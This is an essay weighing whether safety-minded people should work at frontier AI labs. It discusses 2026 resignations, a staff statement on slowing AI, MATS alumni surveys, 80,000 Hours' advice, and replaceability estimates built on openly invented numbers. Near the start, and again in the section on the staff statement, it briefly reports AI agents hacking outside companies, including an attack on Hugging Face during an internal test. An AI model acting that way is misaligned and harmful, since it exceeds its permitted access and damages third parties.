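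Christiano has returned to OpenAI in a role with formal power. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced in September 2026 that he would join its board, and he sits on its Safety and Security Committee. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* describes this committee as the nonprofit's direct means of control over safety decisions. The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This gives him far more power than an ordinary researcher, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before there was any release to halt. The failed dismissal of Altman also shows that a board's legal powers may not survive a revolt by staff and investors.

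### The July 2026 statement

Employees of AI companies signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. A copy of the signatures saved on 28 July 2026 by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total soon passed 1,300.

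Several people from the early history signed, including Leike, Schulman, Gao, Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson. Ziegler had left his doctorate for OpenAI's safety team and now works at Anthropic, and Olsson had grown more worried after joining OpenAI. Eight years after they explained their choices on the 80,000 Hours podcast, both were still willing to say publicly that AI may need to slow down. This is only weak evidence against value drift, because signing was easy. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed. Even so, 267 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names.

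Because the bosses signed too, the statement was more a joint request for help with a problem that no company wanted to solve alone than a protest by staff. That may have made it more persuasive to governments. It also meant that nobody had to oppose their employer to sign.

Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response, while they investigated how their models came to hack outside companies. But the hacking alone gave both companies strong reasons to pause. On 28 August, a month after the statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

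### The autumn resignations

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in early September. He had worked directly on capabilities for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he thought was more cautious. His work was on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he didn't call it fake.

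He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept shares in OpenAI. His case suggests that some people will give up money to leave, and that leaving may be easier before a person has settled in.

Within days, Coxon's post had more than 115 million views. Hubinger and Marks, both still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with parts of it. Neither lost his job for it, at least in the following days, so staff could evidently speak frankly about extinction and stay. But they spoke when they did because Coxon had left.

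Others had resigned with less effect. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety research in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". His was one of at least four prominent exits from AI companies that week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Fortune (2026) attributes much of the difference to timing. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, most of the public saw an internal quarrel at a technology company. Opinion on data centres turned hostile only in February and March 2026, and by September people were ready to believe the worst. Coxon also seems to have had a newspaper story arranged in advance, so someone who resigns on impulse can't count on the same audience.

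Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, says Coxon's announcement made him explain his own departure sooner than planned. He left mostly because of what he could do elsewhere. He doubts that politicians will restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is advancing, and he was about to join METR to help outsiders see it. He can still use what he learned at Anthropic, so his years there may have done good that he couldn't have done if he had never worked there.

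David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI product launches, resigned from the company at the start of October. In an essay for The Atlantic, he said the companies weren't "nearly careful enough" and that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He also said that fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps improving its safeguards.

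Robinson's job let him see closely how launches worked, but apparently didn't give him enough power to slow them. He also said that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees. Fast hiring partly explains this, but it still means that few of his colleagues remember earlier promises, even if nobody's opinions have changed.

### Refusing the work and staying

Bengio ended up urging people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. He has an interest in people following this advice, because his nonprofit, LawZero, needs researchers. It has more than $200 million from Canada and Germany to build AI that stays under human control.

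The day after Coxon's announcement, people on LessWrong were debating a third option. A worried employee could refuse any work they thought harmful, say why, and make the company decide whether to fire them. Supporters argued that a headline about a researcher fired for refusing to make AI more powerful would embarrass a lab more than another resignation, and that colleagues might follow the researcher's example. They also argued that employees who refuse show their sincerity by risking their pay every day, and that the company can't quietly replace them with someone less scrupulous.

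The objections were mostly practical. A rich company can give a difficult employee a harmless job, wait for a mistake and fire them for it. Few tasks are obviously wrong, especially in a safety team, so an employee who refuses one may just look unwilling to work. Outsiders can easily check whether someone has left, but not whether someone who stayed is really refusing, and the person who stayed could believe for years that they were resisting when they weren't.

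One OpenAI researcher says they were determined from their first day not to work on anything harmful, including capabilities, and that this worked. But they had a relaxed manager and an established reputation, and OpenAI's culture was different then. Refusing such work is probably most useful for senior staff, because colleagues will notice their objections and the lab would have to explain dismissing them. For a junior engineer, leaving is simpler and harder to fake.

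### Leverage when AI does the research

Marks thinks that having safety-motivated people at a lab to apply political pressure is a weak strategy now and will soon get weaker. He expects employees to lose influence rapidly as AI takes over more of the research. He says Anthropic's leaders generally respond to good arguments, so better evidence about risk matters more than extra pressure. He also says many of the company's capabilities staff already care about safety, so one more would change little.

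He recognises that his own testimony may be unreliable. If Anthropic's leaders have only tricked him into thinking they are reasonable, he remarks, they will probably trick the next recruit too. He also advises applicants to talk to thoughtful people outside the companies, because staff may select evidence that favours their employer. He would be unlikely to give this advice if his job had entirely overridden his judgement.

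Some invented numbers illustrate his prediction about leverage. Suppose AI does a quarter of a lab's research and a fifth of its human researchers walk out. The lab loses 15% of its output (a fifth of three-quarters), which would hurt in a close race. If AI did 95% of the research, the lab would lose 1% from the same walkout.

The calculation assumes that people and AI work side by side and that the work left to people is the same kind they do now. If AI couldn't proceed without human approval at certain points, the few people who gave that approval would be very hard to replace, and each would have more power than a researcher has today. A refusal by any of them could matter a great deal, so the company would choose them carefully. Protests by ordinary staff would matter less than they do now.

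Employees can also tell the public what they see inside the labs. Coxon's warning carried weight because he had trained the models, and automation won't remove that credibility as long as employees can see what the public can't. But speaking out may become riskier. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over an alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, but other staff will have noticed them.

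Marks seems mostly right about pressure from ordinary employees. They have clearly shown their strength only once, in November 2023, and that took almost the entire company and served the interests of its chief executive. Since then, safety staff have won the freedom to criticise and some public attention, but there is no known case of them forcing a lab to give up a major advance that its leaders wanted.

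### Following the same people over time

A good study of whether working at a lab changes people's judgement would survey applicants before they take the job. It would ask how dangerous they think AI is, how valuable they think lab work is and what would make them quit, then repeat the questions every year. The most useful comparison would be between applicants who narrowly got an offer and those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should start out much alike.

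If new hires quickly become more confident that lab work helps, but their estimate of the danger stays the same, the most likely cause is motivated reasoning. If they gradually stop caring about the danger, even in answers their employer won't see, their values are drifting. If individuals' answers hardly change but the worried people leave first, selection is making the remaining staff less worried on average. Some real learning would look like motivated reasoning, because insiders do know more than outsiders. Asking people again after they leave or their shares vest would help distinguish the two, because a belief based on knowledge should last after the incentive is gone, while one based on motivated reasoning may not.

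The labs' own records would be enough to judge how much influence safety staff have. They could show how often staff asked for a delay, how often they got one, and how much each delay cost the company. If staff regularly get delays when a rival is about to launch, Marks is too pessimistic about what they can do from inside. If they get them only when a delay costs the company little, staff can be heard for years without changing anything important.

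## Does the founders' record apply to someone entering now?

Most people who join a frontier lab now will fill an existing job at a large company. The people whose record they are supposed to learn from mostly founded a company or led a project that few others wanted to lead. An applicant could therefore believe that Amodei and Christiano made AI more dangerous and still doubt that this is much evidence about the effect a junior researcher would have in 2026.

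### Who gets into the history

People who write histories of AI choose subjects whose work turned out to matter. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says he singled out Christiano for not criticising OpenAI in public because Christiano was the most influential alignment researcher there. He adds that he and most of the others did no better. Choosing subjects by their influence is a sensible way to explain how today's AI came about, but a poor way to find out what usually happens when a worried person takes a job at a lab, because it leaves out the people whose work mattered less.

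Choosing people for the size of their effects doesn't necessarily make the record look bad, since some large effects are good. But the famous cases may look worse than they were, because nobody can see a catastrophe that a safety researcher may have prevented, whereas ChatGPT visibly alarmed Google. Marks described a bias that works the other way. The results of acting are easier to observe than the results of not acting, so people looking back tend to overrate action, especially action that gave them more power to act. Nobody knows which bias is stronger.

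People who stayed out are mostly missing from the history. As Ngo understands it, a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning, more than a year before it became common. She didn't publicise it widely because she worried that doing so would speed AI up. Few such decisions become known. Another commenter pointed out that outsiders usually can't distinguish someone who refused to join a lab from someone who couldn't have got a job there. That makes it very hard to compare the people who went in with similar people who didn't.

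The favourable cases can mislead too. One commenter was glad Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but would answer "oh god definitely no" if the average participant in MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, asked about a governance job at the company. Ngo thinks almost all the value of his and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI came from having to learn to deal with people who might be misleading them, which neither had planned on and most of their colleagues did not manage.

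### A few people and the average

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 worried people enter AI. Five of them found or transform a lab and do 100 units of harm each, while each of the other 995 does 0.2 units of good. The whole group does 301 units of net harm, or about 0.3 units per person, even though 99.5% helped. The opposite is also possible, with a few founders doing a lot of good through their caution and hundreds of engineers each making AI slightly more dangerous.

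The average is irrelevant to a typical recruit only if recruits can tell which group they will be in. Someone who knows only that they are one of the thousand has a 1 in 200 chance of being among the five, so their expected effect is the average, 0.3 units of harm. If they have good reason to put the chance at 1 in 2,000, their expected effect becomes 0.15 units of good. The break-even chance is about 1 in 500.

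A new engineer at a company with thousands of staff has good reason to think the chance is small. But it isn't zero, because Geoffrey Irving was an employee, not a founder, when he brought the case for language models to DeepMind. Safety-motivated people are also still founding companies. MATS says around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Most of these are nothing like a frontier lab, but OpenAI and Anthropic also began with safety as a stated aim.

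### From founder to employee

Money for AGI was scarce for DeepMind in 2010 but no longer is, and AI now does part of the labs' research. The supply of people has also grown. Fewer than 100 people worked directly on AI risk in 2017, but about 2,200 applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 round of MATS alone.

Suppose a founder in 2010 brought AGI forward by six months. Suppose also that AGI is now five years away, that 10,000 researchers are working towards it, and that the speed of progress is proportional to their number. One more researcher then brings AGI forward by about one ten-thousandth of five years, or 4.4 hours, which is a thousandth of the founder's effect. If the lab would otherwise have hired someone 90% as productive, hiring this recruit instead brings AGI forward by only a tenth of those 4.4 hours, or 26 minutes.

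The effect of one person's safety work shrinks in the same way. If 1,000 safety researchers together lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points over those five years, one more lowers it by about 0.005 points. The table uses this figure and assumes that each month of acceleration adds 0.10 points to the risk. It shows the results for three possible recruits, with a plus sign where the recruit increases the risk. It also assumes that safety researchers speed up AI as much as anyone else, which is probably too pessimistic.

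| New recruit | AGI arrives sooner by | Risk added by speed | Risk removed by safety work | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities engineer | 4.4 hours | 0.0006 | 0 | +0.0006 |
| Safety researcher | 4.4 hours | 0.0006 | 0.005 | −0.0044 |
| Safety researcher, if such work is a tenth as useful | 4.4 hours | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | +0.0001 |

If a runner-up would have done 90% as much of everything, every figure in the table shrinks to a tenth of its size but keeps its sign. An applicant who argues that the lab would lose little without their programming has to accept that it might also lose little without their safety research.

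Replaceability may also be weaker than the example assumes, because the runner-up may go to a rival lab. The field then still has one more researcher, and the effect is close to the full 4.4 hours. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that companies get more work done when the supply of talent grows, and that their high salaries and fast hiring suggest they are short of good people. It thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight.

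The same correction applies to safety jobs, where a rejected candidate may find work at another safety organisation. That depends on how many vacancies there are and who can fill them. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they needed. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, describes a field where many organisations are hiring but newcomers still struggle to get in. If that is right, employers have enough applicants but too few researchers of particular kinds. A recruit with a rare skill could then matter much more than the average in the table, and an ordinary recruit much less.

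Those organisations have mostly wanted people who could develop an existing line of research through experiments. According to the podcast's introduction, this is starting to change as AI coding agents make the engineering easier. The agents could reduce what a new recruit adds, because a model can do much of the same work, or increase it, because one person can direct many agents. Either could happen in both safety and capabilities research, so automation by itself doesn't make a career at a lab better or worse for the world.

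Each extra researcher has a small effect, but in the example 1,000 of them would together bring AGI forward by about five and a half months, nearly as much as the founder did. The founders' record is therefore more relevant to an organisation that advises or trains thousands of people than to any one of those people.

### Where recruits end up

The most detailed figures come from the training programmes. In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

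About 85 alumni didn't reply. If one in ten of them worked on capabilities, the true share would be about 6%, and people who had moved to capabilities may have been less willing to answer a safety programme's questions. MATS later disclosed that two more alumni from these rounds had chosen "capabilities" in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Of the three in total, one described their job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and another was on Anthropic's pretraining team. The third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which most people would not call capabilities work, so the survey's categories were unreliable even for the few people who chose "capabilities".

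Later figures are higher. A commenter from MATS, using data that follow alumni over time, gave a ratio of eight safety jobs to one capabilities job, which means that about 11% of the people in either kind of job work on capabilities. An independent researcher reviewed the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that 4.5% of them, about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. The researcher worked quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and warned that the results were only a rough guide. The same profiles showed that 139 people had done more than one fellowship, so adding up the programmes' own success figures would count some careers twice.

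Another MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that participation was voluntary and that engaged and successful alumni are heavily over-represented. The published results group respondents by type of employer and don't show how many do capabilities work. An advertisement for the summer 2026 programme lists about 80% of alumni, out of 446 fellows so far, as working directly in AI safety or security, with no details of what the rest do.

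ARENA, which teaches machine-learning skills for safety work, is smaller. It had 33 in-person participants in its fourth round and 27 in its sixth, in September and October 2025. Each report lists helping participants move into AI safety faster as one of the programme's four aims. But groups of this size are too small to reliably estimate the rate of something that happens to perhaps one person in twenty, and a report on a five-week course is a poor guide to where its participants will be five years later. No comparable count seems to exist for people advised by 80,000 Hours, many of whom never go through a fellowship.

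The data are thin, but they suggest that only a small minority of people trained for safety research take jobs openly devoted to capabilities. They are much weaker evidence on whether the others reduce AI risk. A similar survey in 2018 would have correctly counted Christiano and Irving as alignment researchers at OpenAI, but the dispute about their record is over the effects of that research.

The person from MATS who gave the eight-to-one ratio thinks one typical new safety researcher offsets the harm of about 100 typical capabilities researchers, and that 10 would not be a crazy figure. If so, the programme does far more good than harm. Even without that generous estimate, it would do net harm only if each capabilities recruit did more than eight times as much harm as the average safety recruit did good. But this assumes that the average safety job does good. Someone else in the discussion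 worried about research that makes today's models behave well, and so helps companies build stronger ones, without keeping those stronger models under control. Anyone who shares that worry would count some of the eight safety recruits as capabilities recruits.

### 80,000 Hours' advice and its job board

In September 2026, 80,000 Hours was still posting the August 2024 version of its advice on frontier companies, which gives the verdict "it's complicated". That version draws on two surveys in addition to the one with 11 anonymous replies. It is more cautious in smaller ways too than the earlier version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* The claim that "many" roles had high potential to reduce risk was changed to "some". The earlier version also listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance among the advantages, whereas the newer one warns that wanting to influence the company's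 culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining.

In the newer version, 80,000 Hours also considers a simple rule against doing work if one of its main effects is to speed up progress towards AI that could transform society. It calls this rule pretty reasonable while nobody knows how to build such AI safely, but doesn't treat it as decisive in every case. It guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall, even when it speeds up AI, and concedes that people disagree strongly about which research does.

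Some of the advice is outdated, namely that training larger models contributes most to acceleration and that work done after the main training, such as fine-tuning, is generally less likely to contribute directly. Labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning at that later stage, so a job in "post-training" may speed up AI much more than the advice suggests.

The organisation's job board has caused more argument than its written advice, because people can use the board without reading the advice. Remmelt Ellen complained in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that readers click on a listing, go straight to the company's page and can join a lab unprepared. A reader asked him whether it would be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind worked on safety, or if the labs gave those jobs to less capable or less worried people. Ellen would prefer the jobs not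 to exist, a view that depends on safety teams achieving little.

In response to such complaints, 80,000 Hours said that working at a lab could be the best step for some readers, even outside safety. Its stated policy is now narrower. When a later critic complained of dozens of listings at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, some of them in capabilities and lobbying, with salaries above $300,000, a staff member asked which ones. The staff member said that the job board does not list capabilities jobs at frontier companies and aims to list only jobs that can make a meaningful contribution to safety. The critic replied that there was no serious reason to think anyone could keep a superintelligent AI under control in the long run, so safety research at companies trying to build one was only good publicity. If that is true, no selection of listings at those companies would be acceptable, so checking individual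 jobs can't settle their disagreement.

Another commenter objected that the board describes its jobs as handpicked to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems, which suggests that doing them well is good for the world. The commenter wrote that someone who thought prisons were deplorable could not honestly advertise work as a prison guard that way, even if they hoped to attract kinder guards. The staff member agreed with much of this. The board would not list a harmful job in the hope that its readers would do less harm than whoever else might take it, because that was "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". It also would not list a job that someone had to do badly to do good.

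The policy's one exception is that the board might list a job in which the average new employee would make the world worse but one of the board's readers would make it better, although the staff member couldn't immediately think of an example. For such a job to exist, the readers would have to be unusually good at avoiding harm. The history of the labs is a reason to doubt that they are, since the people involved also knew about the risk and meant to reduce it.

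### Marks's advice and the effect on other people

Sam Marks thinks that speeding up a preferred AI developer is very unlikely to be anyone's best option. He lists several places to work that he considers substantially better, including METR, Redwood Research, the British and American government institutes that test AI, and the safety teams at AI companies. He also thinks it plausible that some researchers on those safety teams should leave for outside organisations, depending on the case. His advice is more credible because he leads a team at Anthropic, which would presumably benefit if more people ignored it.

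But Marks is comparing a job with its alternatives, and a job can be worse than the alternatives and still reduce the risk. He comes closer to the question of harm in the comments on *What just happened?*, where he says he checks his own work by asking himself how he would feel if every AI developer could read his research. If he would be glad, he takes that as good evidence that his main aim isn't to help Anthropic beat its competitors.

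Whether a researcher publishes is a useful check on motives but a weaker one on effects, since a published method can speed up every lab at once. Marks admits that he publishes less than he used to. He says some of his work is routine, some involves Anthropic's private training methods, and some would make models more commercially valuable, so colleagues who want to win the race might oppose publishing it. Ngo answered that people who design weapons-targeting systems would have the same trouble publishing their results.

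A recruit can also do harm through other people. Marks set out this argument as he understood it from Ngo, assuming for the sake of argument that his own research is valuable. By calling his research AI safety, Marks gives credibility to a label that companies use in recruiting. A recruiter could tell an engineer that joining the capabilities staff indirectly supports safety work like Marks's. Marks would then be helping to fill jobs he considers harmful. On this argument, he should at least stop using the label.

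Marks thought this made a lot of sense. He replied that people are too easily drawn into disputes about groups and overrate their importance. He prefers to write in public about technical questions he understands, without denouncing or promoting anyone, so that readers can take his words at face value. That is a good reason for him not to denounce anyone, but it doesn't show that the effect on recruitment is small. Ngo said the summary captured only part of his view, because dropping a label wouldn't fix the self-serving reasoning that had let companies take it over.

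On the invented figures in the table, a safety researcher would have to attract more than seven additional capabilities engineers to cancel the good their own work does. A well-known scientist might attract that many over a career, but an unknown new hire almost certainly wouldn't, so the argument about credibility is weaker for ordinary recruits than for famous ones. If safety work is only a tenth as useful as the table assumes, though, the researcher is already doing slight harm, and attracting anyone to capabilities work adds to it.

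Ngo's advice to choose as if for many people relies partly on others imitating the choice. If every ten recruits lead, on average, one more person to follow them, and followers inspire others at the same rate, the total effect is 1.11 times what it would be without imitation. Imitation doesn't change whether the effect is good or bad as long as followers do the same sort of work as the person they copied. They may not, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for jobs in reducing catastrophic risk.
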